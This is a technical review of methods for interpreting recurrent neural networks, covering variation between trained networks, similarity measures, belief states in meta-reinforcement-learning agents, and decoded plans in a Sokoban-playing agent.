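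Lazy networks retain much of their random initial weights, which differ between networks, so their dynamics vary. With more feature learning, networks develop similar dynamics, but their weights move further from their starting values and end up further apart. The networks with more feature learning also overfitted to the trial lengths used in training, which may be why their errors on longer trials varied more.

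The effect of size depends on holding feature learning constant, because widening a standard network tends to make its learning lazier, which can increase the variation in dynamics. The results also depend on the measure, because the same changes did not have the same effects on the geometry of activity. Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or penalties on the weights for researchers who want a common mechanism, and smaller networks or lazy learning for those studying individual differences.

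### Searching for solutions that training misses

If 50 networks agree, the task may require their solution, or the training method may favour it. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* describes a way to tell these apart. The researchers train a reference network, then train a second one on the same task with an extra penalty:

loss = task error + λ × (how well the second network's activity linearly predicts the reference network's activity)

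The penalty measures how well a new network's activity predicts the activity of an earlier reference network. The activity that determines the output is removed first, since any two successful networks must share it. A third network is penalised for predicting either of the first two, and so on. If the penalty instead measured how well the reference predicts the new network, the new network could lower the penalty by keeping a copy of the old solution and adding a lot of irrelevant activity.

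For comparison, the researchers trained 40 ordinary networks per task, ten for each of four scales of starting weights. In the context-dependent task and in MemoryPro, these networks found the familiar line and ring attractors whatever the scale. The penalised networks found other solutions:

| Task | Ordinary networks | Penalised networks |
|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | A line of fixed points in each context | Oscillations, with the context harder to decode linearly |
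| Three-bit memory | Eight stable fixed points | No stable points at the eight output states |
| MemoryPro | A ring of fixed points that holds the direction still | A rotating code for the direction, around unstable fixed points |

Ordinary networks usually performed better than penalised ones under the conditions used in training. But the first penalised MemoryPro network did much better than ordinary networks when the input was noisy and the memory period took up most of the trial, and much worse when the memory period was short. The second seems simply to have learned the task less well. These few networks show that a ring attractor is not the only way to perform MemoryPro, but not how many other ways there are.

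Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, explain why training favours persistent activity. They study a linear network that receives a number as a brief pulse and must output it after a delay τ, measured in unit time constants. Let the readout vector c have length 1, the recurrent weights be αccᵀ and the input weights be βc. The output is then correct if

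β e^((α − 1)τ) = 1

With τ = 5, a network without recurrent connections (α = 0) needs an input weight β of e⁵, or about 148, while a recurrent weight of α = 0.9 reduces this to e^0.5, or about 1.65. For delays of at least one time constant, the total weights are smallest as α approaches 1, which gives a line attractor. Gradient descent from small starting weights finds a similar rank-one solution.

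This memory persists long after the network has responded, so it requires a lot of activity. When Qian and Pehlevan minimised activity instead, the best networks resembled a chain that passes the signal through many directions and amplifies it just before it is needed. These networks were more sensitive to noise, and the directions with the most variance were not the ones with the most influence on the output.

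### The order in which a network learns its tasks

The networks with unit clusters in the 20-task battery had learned all their tasks interleaved, while an animal usually learns one task after another. A network trained in the ordinary way on tasks in sequence forgets the earlier ones. The 2019 group reduced this forgetting with a continual-learning method that limits changes to the weights earlier tasks depend on. After learning a memory task, their networks could learn five decision tasks and still perform the memory task well, though they learned the context-dependent tasks much more slowly.

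The order of training also changed how the units were divided between tasks. With interleaved training, the distribution of fractional task variance (FTV) for Ctx DM 1 and Ctx DM 2 had three peaks, one at each end for the units private to one task and one in the middle for the shared units. With the continual-learning method, the middle peak was strong and the end peaks were small. Networks in which only some connections could change also had mostly a single peak.

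The group then computed the same distribution from the 2013 recordings of monkeys that judged motion or colour. The distribution for these neurons, in and around the frontal eye field, had one broad peak, like that of the networks trained in sequence. The group suggested that an adult brain may not develop the best circuit for a new task because it also has to preserve what it learned before. But gated tanh networks with interleaved training also had a single peak, though a narrower one, so the shape of this one distribution is not enough to determine how an animal learned.

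*Organizing recurrent network dynamics by task-computation to enable continual learning* describes a way to prevent forgetting by protecting the dynamics in the subspaces that earlier tasks use, rather than protecting weights. New dynamics that would interfere have to use directions at right angles to those subspaces, but the network can still reuse old motifs, which speeds up learning of similar tasks. According to the abstract, networks trained on tasks in sequence are also organised differently from those trained on all tasks at once.

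Another method, replay, mixes stored examples of old tasks into the training on new ones. In August 2026, *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* reported that replay preserves behaviour while the activity behind it keeps changing, which neuroscientists call representational drift. A recurrent network learned 18 tasks in sequence. With replay, its accuracy on almost every task it had learned stayed at 95% or above. But its activity over whole trials of an early task changed, and the correlation between checkpoints 17 tasks apart fell to 0.59. The units' average activity was more stable (0.63) than their time courses (0.43). States from the same period of the trial still resembled one another more than states from different periods did. A map of what each unit does can therefore become outdated after further training, even if the network's behaviour has not changed.

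The study compared other learning rules only in image classifiers, because these rules did not work reliably enough in the recurrent networks. In the classifiers, strongly protecting important weights almost stopped the drift but impaired later learning. Penalising changes to the old representation during replay had a similar drawback.

Two networks can produce identical outputs and still learn differently. *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* (2026) describes two rank-one networks that differ only in certain overlaps between their weight vectors. These overlaps don't affect the loss, but when training resumes, the networks change in different ways and their outputs diverge.

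### Three ways to compare networks

To say that two networks are similar, researchers need a measure that ignores the arbitrary numbering of units. Suppose the matrices X and Y hold the hidden states of two networks, with one row per condition and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean. The linear version of centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

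where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of M. CKA is 1 if the two sets of states have the same shape, apart from rotation and overall size. Procrustes distance instead rotates one set of states to fit the other and measures the remaining difference:

d(X, Y) = min over Q of ‖X − YQ‖

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection, and a distance of 0 is a perfect match. Both measures compare geometry.

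Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which Mitchell Ostrow and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares how states change. It first adds extra dimensions to each network's activity, for example delayed copies, so that a linear rule can approximate nonlinear dynamics. It then fits a matrix A that predicts each state from the one before it. Finally, it computes

DSA(A₁, A₂) = min over C of ‖A₁ − C A₂ C⁻¹‖

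where C is again a rotation or reflection.

Suppose two networks remember one of four directions as the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Network 1 holds each state fixed. Network 2 rotates every state by 90 degrees at each step, so (1, 0) becomes (0, 1), then (−1, 0). At any moment, the four states of each network form the same square, so CKA is 1 and Procrustes distance is 0. But A₁ is the identity matrix, and A₂ has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). No choice of C makes them equal, and the four entries of their difference all have size 1, so the DSA distance is √4 = 2. The ring attractor and the rotating code for MemoryPro differ in much the same way.

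CKA also depends on how researchers arrange the data. In this example, it falls from 1 to 0 if they pool the states from four successive steps before computing it.

Geometric measures can also give a low score to networks that share a solution. Suppose network 2 contains an exact copy of network 1's two units, which are uncorrelated and have equal variance, plus a third unit that has ten times the variance and is unrelated to the task. CKA is then 2/(√2 × √102), or about 0.14. Measures can also give a high score to networks that don't share a solution. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used a related measure, which finds the linear combinations of two networks' activity that correlate best, and found that a trained tanh network could resemble untrained networks more than it resembled a trained ReLU network. A similarity score therefore needs untrained networks as a baseline.

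DSA scores depend on settings such as the number of delayed copies of the activity, so Huang and colleagues kept these settings fixed for each task and also compared samples of activity from the same network. DSA also estimates the dynamics from activity alone, so it cannot distinguish networks that have identical activity but respond differently when perturbed.

### Testing methods on known answers

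An analysis method could give the same wrong answer for every network, so agreement between networks does not show that the answer is right. Researchers can check the method by applying it to a system whose dynamics they already know. The Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark of Versteeg and colleagues provides such a test for models that infer dynamics from neural recordings. It includes networks trained on the three-bit memory task, the 15-task battery and control of a simulated arm. A simulator turns the activity of some of the networks' units into artificial nerve impulses. The model being tested receives only these impulses and, in some cases, the network's inputs. Researchers then compare the dynamics it infers with the original network's dynamics.

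The benchmark scores three properties separately:

| Property | Test when the answer is known | What a low score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Do the inferred firing rates match the true ones? | The model is too simple |
| Simplicity | Can the true hidden states linearly predict the inferred ones? | The model has invented features |
| Input accuracy | Can the inferred inputs linearly predict the true ones? | The model may confuse inputs with internal dynamics |

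Versteeg and colleagues fitted 30 models with 3 to 64 dimensions to the three-bit network. Models with three dimensions reconstructed the firing rates poorly, while larger models had more and more features that the network lacked. In a real recording, nobody knows the true rates or states, so the benchmark also includes substitutes for the first two tests. One measures how well a model predicts the activity of neurons that were left out of its input. The other measures how well the model's hidden states can be recovered from its predicted firing rates, since features that the network lacks tend not to affect those rates. Across the 30 models, both substitutes agreed closely with the tests that use the true rates and states.

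There is no such substitute for input accuracy, and inaccurate inputs were the most deceptive failure. When models also had to infer their inputs, some with inaccurate inputs reproduced almost exactly the same activity as some with accurate ones. Only the models with accurate inputs recovered the expected fixed points. A model can attribute every change of state to an input, in which case it needs no internal memory.

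The linear test for simplicity can also flag a harmless distortion of the true states as an invented feature, so the benchmark includes DSA too. Even a model that passes every test on the arm network would not make that network easier to explain.

### A checklist for a complete analysis

How much evidence an analysis needs depends on its claim. A claim that a variable is decodable needs only the second test below, while a claim about how networks in general solve a task needs nearly all of them. A complete analysis should:

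1. Test the network outside its training conditions, for example with longer delays, and explain its errors as well as its successes.
2. Compare each probe with probes trained on shuffled labels, on an untrained network and on the raw input.
3. Change the activity that supposedly carries the information, and compare the effect with equally large changes in random directions.
4. Show that the state passes near the fixed points in the explanation, and report the speed threshold used to find them.
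5. Predict what a change to particular weights will do before making the change.
6. Repeat the analysis with other starting weights and at least one other architecture or activation function, and report any networks left out.
7. Search for a different solution to the same task, and name an experiment that would distinguish the two.
8. Compare networks in both geometry and dynamics, with untrained networks and repeated samples from one network as baselines.
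9. Run the whole procedure on a system with known dynamics.
10. Report how much of the behaviour and activity the explanation leaves out.

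## Agents that must infer their task

An agent trained by reinforcement learning usually has no rule input and no target output. It may be in any of several situations that look the same but require different actions, and it can tell which one it is in only by acting and observing the results. Its hidden state must then hold an estimate of the task, which researchers can look for with the methods they use on multitask networks.

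### Learning with frozen weights

In a two-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between two levers, each of which pays out with an unknown probability. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) trained a recurrent network on a long series of such problems, with new probabilities in each episode. At every step, the network received the current observation, its last action and the last reward. After training, they froze the weights and tested the network on new problems.

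The network still learned, trying both levers and gradually settling on the better one about as efficiently as standard bandit algorithms. Only the hidden state could change during an episode, so the learning must have taken place there. Researchers call this meta-reinforcement learning, because the slow training of the weights produces a second, faster learning process in the network's activity.

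The fast process depends on the tasks used in training. When the two probabilities always added up to 1, the network found the better lever sooner, because a result on one lever was also evidence about the other. In another experiment, the probabilities alternated between stable and volatile periods. The network adjusted its choices faster in volatile periods, and the activity of 37% of its units tracked the volatility.

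The clearest example of a network inferring its situation comes from a task with two cues. Only one cue led to a reward, and the cues sometimes switched roles without warning. At the start of each trial, the hidden states of the 48-unit network formed two clusters, one for each cue that could be the rewarded one. After a trial with one cue revealed a switch, the state moved to the other cluster, and the network's reward prediction for the other cue changed before it had seen that cue again. The hidden state therefore served the same function as the rule input in a multitask network.

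Training does not always get this far. In a more visual task, a new pair of images appeared every six trials, and only one image in each pair earned a reward. Only 14 of 50 networks learned which image to choose after a single trial, and the published learning curve averages those 14.

### A belief as a position on a line

An ideal observer would solve these problems by keeping a belief state, which gives the probability of each possible situation given everything seen so far. Suppose there are two possible tasks. In task A, the left lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the right lever 20%, and in task B these rates are reversed. A reward from the left lever is then four times as likely in task A as in task B, so it multiplies the odds in favour of A by four.

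| Results so far | Odds in favour of A | Belief in A | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Left lever pays | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Left lever pays again | 16 | 0.94 | 2.77 |
| Left lever fails to pay | 4 | 0.8 | 1.39 |

The belief rises by 0.3 after the first reward and by only 0.14 after the second, but the log odds rise by ln 4, or about 1.39, each time. A network can therefore store the belief as a position along a single direction in its hidden state. Each result pushes the state a fixed distance one way or the other, and a line attractor can hold it in place between results. The network only has to compute 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) to recover the belief from the position x.

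The direction of the push depends on the action and the reward together. A reward on the left and a failure on the right both favour A, while the other two combinations favour B. The network needs its nonlinear units to combine the two, because adding separate effects of the action and the reward can't produce this pattern.

The general rule for updating a belief b after action a and observation o is

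b_new(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum adjusts the old belief for possible changes in the situation, using the probability T that situation s changes into s′. The factor O is the probability of the observation in situation s′, and the results are scaled to add up to 1. In the example, the task never changes, so the sum equals the old belief.

If the task instead had a 10% chance of switching at each step, a belief of 0.94 would fall to 0.94 × 0.9 + 0.06 × 0.1 = 0.85 before the next result arrived, and the log odds would fall from 2.77 to 1.76. Without new evidence, the belief would keep drifting towards 0.5. When the task can switch, an ideal agent's state should therefore drift slowly along a line back to the middle, where there is a single fixed point. In principle, a trained agent's fixed points can show whether its dynamics suit a permanent task or one that can switch.

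The number of directions needed is one less than the number of possible tasks. If each lever can have any payout probability, there are infinitely many possible tasks, but an ideal agent can still summarise its experience in four numbers, the counts of successes and failures on each lever.

### Comparing agents with an ideal observer

Meta-training rewards an agent for its average performance over many tasks it cannot tell apart in advance. The best policy for this objective is Bayes-optimal, meaning it chooses the best action given the exact belief state. This describes only the agent's behaviour and leaves open whether a trained network produces it by computing anything like a belief.

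Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, tested this on 14 tasks for which they could calculate the optimal solution. In ten tasks the network had to predict the next observation, such as the toss of a coin with an unknown bias, and the other four were two-armed bandits. They trained ten gated networks on each task, with episodes of 20 steps. The trained networks behaved almost identically to the optimal agents.

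To compare the computations, they borrowed the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if a fixed map turns each state of the second into a state of the first, so that the two machines then move through matching states and produce the same outputs. If each can simulate the other, they perform the same computation. The test for networks has four steps:

1. Give the trained network and the optimal agent the same inputs and record their states.
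2. Reduce the network's state to as many principal components as the optimal agent has numbers in its state, which is between two and four.
3. Train a small feedforward network to map one agent's states to the other's, using 500 episodes.
4. On 500 new episodes, measure the error in the mapped states, then put them into the second agent and compare its outputs with those of the first.

Mapping network states to optimal ones worked well and hardly changed the outputs, but mapping optimal states to network states sometimes changed them noticeably. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks store more information than the task requires. For a coin with an unknown bias, the optimal agent only counts heads and tails, so it is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads. Suppose a network is at (0.6, 0.1) after the first sequence and at (0.6, −0.1) after the second.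 Dropping the second number maps both to the optimal state. But no function can map that one state back to two different points, and the best compromise, (0.6, 0), matches neither.

The procedure may also account for some of the difference. Putting a mapped state into the network involved setting all the remaining principal components to their averages, which could change the output by itself.

Untrained networks show why mapping in only one direction is not enough. In the bandit tasks, a map from an untrained network's states to the optimal states was often about as accurate as a map from a trained network's states. A large random network tends to reach a different state after every history, so its state contains the whole history in scrambled form, and a flexible map can compute the belief from it.

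In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on a wider range of tasks. One is the Tiger task, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors and a treasure is behind the other. The agent loses 100 points if it opens the tiger's door and gains 10 if it opens the other. It can also give up 1 point to listen for the tiger, but what it hears is sometimes wrong.

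If listening is right 80% of the time, the beliefs are the same as in the lever example. After one sound from the left, the agent should assign probability 0.8 to the tiger being behind the left door. Opening the right door then earns 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 points on average. After a second sound from the left, opening the right door earns about +3.5 points on average. A good agent therefore has to track both which door is more likely to hide the tiger and how probable that is.

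Kuo and colleagues compared two agents whose recurrent layer feeds into a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, before the agent chooses an action. The first agent learned only to maximize reward. In the second, the recurrent layer and the bottleneck learned only to predict the next observation and reward, and only the part that chooses actions learned to maximize reward. Both agents came close to the optimal return on most tasks, but the predictive agent's bottleneck was consistently closer to the true belief state. Neither agent's recurrent layer resembled the belief state. Agents that perform equally well can therefore differ in whether they have a compact belief, and researchers who examined only the recurrent layers would not have found one in either agent.

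The difference affected behaviour when gathering information was hard. In one bandit with 11 levers, a target lever gave 5 points, nine others gave 1, and the last gave a small reward whose size revealed which lever was the target. The agent trained on reward alone learned to pull the informative lever first but did not use the information consistently. Only the predictive agent learned the optimal policy. In a version of the Tiger task where the tiger moves, the predictive agent also coped better when listening became more reliable than in training, scoring −15.9 on average compared with −25.6 for the other agent. These experiments varied the training objective and did not manipulate the belief directly, so they do not prove that the better belief caused the better scores.

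### Networks trained only to predict reward

A network can develop some features of a belief state even when it neither acts nor predicts observations. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) bases its tasks on experiments with mice, in which an odour appears and a reward follows 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. The reward always comes in Task 1, but in Task 2 it fails to come on 10% of trials, without any signal, so the passing of time without a reward is evidence that none will come. If no reward has come by the median reward time, the probability that the trial has none has risen from 0.1 to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18.

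The networks had to estimate value, the total future reward with later rewards counting for less. They learned from the reward prediction error

δ_t = r_t + γV_(t+1) − V_t

where r is the reward, V the estimated value, and γ = 0.93 the discount per 200-millisecond step. If the estimates are right, this error is zero on average. The researchers trained 12 gated networks with 50 units on each task. Their prediction errors became nearly identical to those of a model that used exact beliefs, and reproduced a pattern in the mice's dopamine neurons. In Task 1, later rewards were less surprising because the reward was bound to come soon, while in Task 2 they were more surprising because the trial increasingly looked like one without a reward.

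Hennig and colleagues then used linear regression to recover the belief, a list of 25 probabilities, from the hidden state. The regression explained 61% of the variance in the belief in Task 1 and 67% in Task 2, compared with 38% and 41% before training. Training had therefore made the networks encode more of the belief, even though they were trained on only a single number.

Networks with only two units also estimated value accurately, but beliefs were much harder to recover from their activity. The researchers conclude that a belief-like representation is not necessary for this task. The regression may exaggerate the difference, because a linear readout of two units can produce only points on a plane, and the 25 probabilities do not lie on one. The belief in these tasks depends only on the last event and how long ago it happened, so two units could hold all this information in a form that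 linear regression would miss.

Randomly initialised networks could also pass the linear tests. With suitable starting weights and a trained readout, they estimated value nearly as well as fully trained networks, and their activity could be mapped to beliefs. But their dynamics were different. In Task 2, the exact belief returns to its resting state 15 steps after an odour if no reward comes, while the best random network took about 200 steps after either an odour or a reward. Every trained network, like the exact belief, returned faster after a reward than after an odour.

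In a third task, the reward was either small or large for five trials at a time, so the network had to infer which kind of block it was in. The network the researchers examined appeared to have two resting states between trials, one for each kind of block. During a very long wait, both converged to the same fixed point. But they stayed apart for as long as the intervals used in training, so the network could remember the kind of block without two true attractors.

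Some recent designs build beliefs into the agent instead of leaving them to training. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the hidden state that the policy reads with two quantities, an estimate and its uncertainty. The uncertainty is useful because a lever that has given a reward on one of two pulls has the same average as one that has given a reward on 50 of 100, but the agent can learn much more from trying the first. *SkyNet* (2026) keeps an ordinary hidden state and trains it with extra outputs that predict outcomes. A part of a network labeled "uncertainty" may not hold the right value, so these agents need the same comparison with an ideal observer.

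### Maps and remembered choices

Outside such small tasks, nobody can calculate the exact belief state, so researchers have to choose particular facts to look for, such as the agent's location. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023) describes agents that sense only their own movement and have to reach a point specified by its distance in two directions. They succeeded about 95% of the time in new environments, using memories of roughly the last 1,000 steps. They followed walls and took shortcuts, and some of their units signalled collisions. Their hidden states also contained maps of the surroundings, although nothing in their architecture was designed for mapping. The maps were selective, and their contents depended on the task.

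In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) combined decoding with a detailed study of behaviour. Their environment, ForageWorld, is a grid of 96 by 96 squares. The agent sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it and has to find food and water, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out and slowly refill, and each episode has a new layout. The agent has four resources, which are health, food, drink and energy. Its reward at every step is 0.1 × (1 + the number of resources above half − the number below half), so it gets 0.5 when all four are above half and 0.3 when one is below.

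The agent was a 512-unit gated network. In a new arena, it first looped out from its starting point and back, covering new directions each time. Later it moved more directly between patches it had already found. Nothing in the reward encouraged exploration for its own sake. An agent without recurrent connections performed much worse, so the task requires memory.

To find out what guided the agent's returns, the researchers fitted a regression model to its choices between known patches, taken 50 steps before each time it ate. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently and where it had seen more cows, met fewer predators and eaten less often. It also preferred patches where its estimate of its position had been less accurate. In a later account of the work under the same title, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) report this last preference only for some runs.

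The researchers also trained linear decoders on the hidden state from the first three quarters of each episode and tested them on the rest. The decoders recovered the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance, up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. The researchers did not try to decode the patch histories, so the evidence that the agent remembers cows and predators comes from its choices.

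Decoding position worked only because the agent was trained to report its current position relative to the start, as well as to earn reward. Without this extra objective, decoding fell to chance, and the agent did worse in large arenas. Reward alone therefore did not produce the map-like code, although it did produce the maps in the blind agents. Removing an objective also changes everything else the network learns, so this comparison is weak evidence that the agent uses the position signal. Disturbing the signal in a trained agent and watching where it goes would be stronger evidence.

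Simmons-Edler and colleagues decoded an agent's future positions from its hidden state and interpreted this as a sign of planning. But the agent's current position and habitual routes may be enough to predict roughly where it will be in 50 steps. A useful control would be a decoder that receives only the agent's true position and recent movements. If decoding from the hidden state were no more accurate than this control, there would be no need to suppose that the hidden state contained a plan.

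### What a belief leaves open

The rewarded cue, the tiger's door and the position of a food patch are facts about the world, which an agent can track accurately whatever its goal. Suppose two agents perform the Tiger task, one trained with the usual points and the other with the points for the two doors swapped. After two sounds from the left, both should believe with probability 0.94 that the tiger is on the left. The first agent opens the right door and the second opens the left one, but a probe for the tiger's location would give the same result for both.

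Hennig and colleagues note that a full belief state is sufficient for any task in the same environment, such as finding water when thirsty or food when hungry. It therefore can't show which of these tasks an agent is pursuing. An incomplete belief is more informative, because training on reward does not push a network to keep distinctions that never affect the reward. The selective maps of the blind agents fit this idea. But random networks retain facts without being trained to, and the ForageWorld agent encoded its position because a separate objective required it, so a fact may be in the hidden state for reasons other than serving the agent's goal.

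## Reading plans in a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban

A plan is a sequence of future actions, unlike a belief state, which describes the agent's current situation. The most detailed work on plans in a recurrent network concerns an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target square. The player can push only one box at a time and cannot pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

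### An agent trained on reward alone

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent gained 10 points for solving a level and 1 for pushing a box onto a target. It lost 1 point for pushing a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. Researchers call the agent "model-free" because the network had no built-in model of the rules and no search procedure.

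Its core has three gated recurrent layers. Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, each a grid with one value for every square of the board. The network updates these values with kernels, small grids of weights that it applies the same way at every square. A 3-by-3 kernel combines the values on a square and its eight neighbours, so information mostly travels one square per update. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times. Each run is called a tick, and the design is called DRC(3,3) after its three layers and three ticks. A final part of the network turns the result into probabilities for the four possible moves and an estimate of future reward.

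After a billion steps of training, the agent solved 99% of new levels, compared with 84% for an agent designed to simulate future moves. Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour, expecting a planning agent to cope with new layouts, learn from limited data and improve when given more time. To test whether more time helped, they made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level while the network kept running. The extra steps improved its results by about 5% on medium levels, which a weaker network had failed ten times. A recurrent network without the grid layout did not benefit.

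### Pacing to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own copy of the network, with a penalty of 0.1 per step. They gave it "thinking steps", in which it receives the same observation again and its moves have no effect. Six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium levels by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels that it solved only with this extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have the extra time. The extra time seems to keep the network from making a first push that looks good but blocks the rest of the level.

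The agent also learned to gain thinking time on its own. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step lowers its score. The researchers call this pacing. They recorded 13,702 such cycles on medium levels, most of which began within the first five steps. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with an equal number of thinking steps, the agent still followed its original path for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels.

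They then trained new networks that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. The smaller the penalty for standing still, the more often these networks did it, while the total number of steps spent pacing or standing still stayed roughly constant. Some cycles may be accidental, but this is good evidence that most of them serve to give the network more time to compute.

### Probing for future moves

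An agent could play better with more time for reasons other than a plan. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for a plan in the hidden state of another DRC(3,3) agent, which they had trained themselves. They expected the network to store its plan square by square, and defined two variables for each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square
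- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square

Either variable can also have the value "never". The correct values depend on what the agent went on to do, so the researchers could assign them only after an episode had ended.

Their linear probes read the 32 values that one layer holds for one square and predict the variable for that square. There are many squares the agent never visits, so a probe could be right most of the time by always answering "never". The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which is high only if a probe finds most of the squares with a given value and is usually right when it predicts that value. The best probes' scores, averaged over the five values, were 0.93 for boxes and 0.86 for the agent. Probes that read the raw observation of the same square scored 0.25 and 0.23.

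When the probe was also given the eight surrounding squares, its best score for boxes rose only from 0.93 to 0.95 if it read the network's activations, but from 0.25 to 0.52 if it read the raw observation. The network therefore stores most of what the probe needs for a square at that square's own position.

Across the whole board, the predictions usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. When Bush and colleagues held the agent still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate over those 15 ticks. In hand-designed levels, several routes grew at once, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. In one level, an early route took a box down a corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that kept the corridor open replaced it. In another level, two boxes at first had routes to the same target, then one route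 switched to a different target. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the network corrects its plans.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) used similar probes to study pacing. The F1 score of the decoded plan rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them. But plans were also worse at the start of a cycle (51% compared with 68%), so they had more room to improve. The experiments that replaced cycles with thinking steps are more convincing.

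### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent uses the decoded plan by changing that plan. A probe has a vector of weights for each value it can predict, and adding the vector for "right" to the hidden state at a square makes the probe more likely to predict "right" there. They built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short or a long path, and another 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long path. When they didn't change its hidden state, the agent took the short path.

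The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares along the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An intervention counted as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the intervention with random vectors of similar length.

| Layer changed | Agent's path, probe vectors | Agent's path, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
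|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

In most cases, random vectors worked almost a third of the time, so disturbing the short route can be enough. The probe vectors did much better, as expected if the agent follows the plan that the probes decode.

The researchers also used the method to improve the agent's play. In another 200 levels, a box stood beside a target at the entrance of a corridor, with a second box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor. The agent solved none of these levels without thinking steps, but most of them when given enough. A vector that represented either stepping into the corridor or pushing the first box aside let the agent solve levels without thinking steps. The effect depended on the layer. In layer 2, the vector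 for stepping into the corridor worked well, but the one for pushing the box aside did no better than a random vector.

Bush and colleagues also saved the network after every million steps for the first 50 million of its 250 million training steps, and trained new probes on each version. Versions with more accurate probes gained more from thinking steps. Many abilities improve early in training, so this correlation is weaker evidence than the interventions. In the network from the 2024 study, most of the benefit from thinking time also appeared early, within the first 70 million of two billion steps.

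### Channels that hold the plan

A probe can recover a plan without revealing how the network builds it. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the network from the 2024 study by hand. They could read many of them without a probe. In a box-right channel, for example, strong activity on a square means the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

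| Group | Channels | What strong activity on a square indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | The agent will push a box from here in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will move from here in the channel's direction |
| Combined path | 29 | A mixture of planned moves in several directions |
| Next action | 8 | The agent's next move, shown at its own square or across the whole board |
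| Entities | 8 | Mainly a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Nothing the researchers could identify |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. To check the labels, the researchers used linear regression to predict each channel's activity from the current layout and the agent's future moves. For box-movement channels, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the actual activity, compared with 0.21 when the regression used only the current layout. The labels therefore capture much, though far from all, of what these channels do.

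Some path channels specialise in moves up to about ten steps ahead, and others in moves about 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. The long-term channel stores the second push until the first box has passed, and then the push is transferred to the short-term channel.

### Following one box

The kernels between path channels show how a plan grows. In a simplified version of a level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, a box is at row 1, column 1 of an open area, and its target is at row 3, column 3. The box can reach the target by going down then right, or right then down.

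The kernels that process the image start paths at both the box and the target. Box-down and box-right both become active at the box's square, (1, 1). Near the target, box-right becomes active at (3, 2) and box-down at (2, 3), the two squares from which one more push would put the box on the target.

Plan extension kernels then lengthen these fragments:

1. A forward kernel copies box-down activity to the square below, where the push would put the box. Activity at (1, 1) therefore spreads to (2, 1).
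2. A backward kernel copies box-right activity to the square on the left, from which the box would have come. Activity at (3, 2) therefore spreads to (3, 1).
3. A turn kernel passes activity between channels. Pushing the box down from (2, 1) would put it at (3, 1), so box-down activity at (2, 1) strengthens box-right at (3, 1).

The two fragments now connect to form a plan: push down from (1, 1) and (2, 1), then right from (3, 1) and (3, 2). The other route forms in the same way. These kernels contain part of a model of the game because each one encodes where a box ends up after a push, although training did not require the network to predict this.

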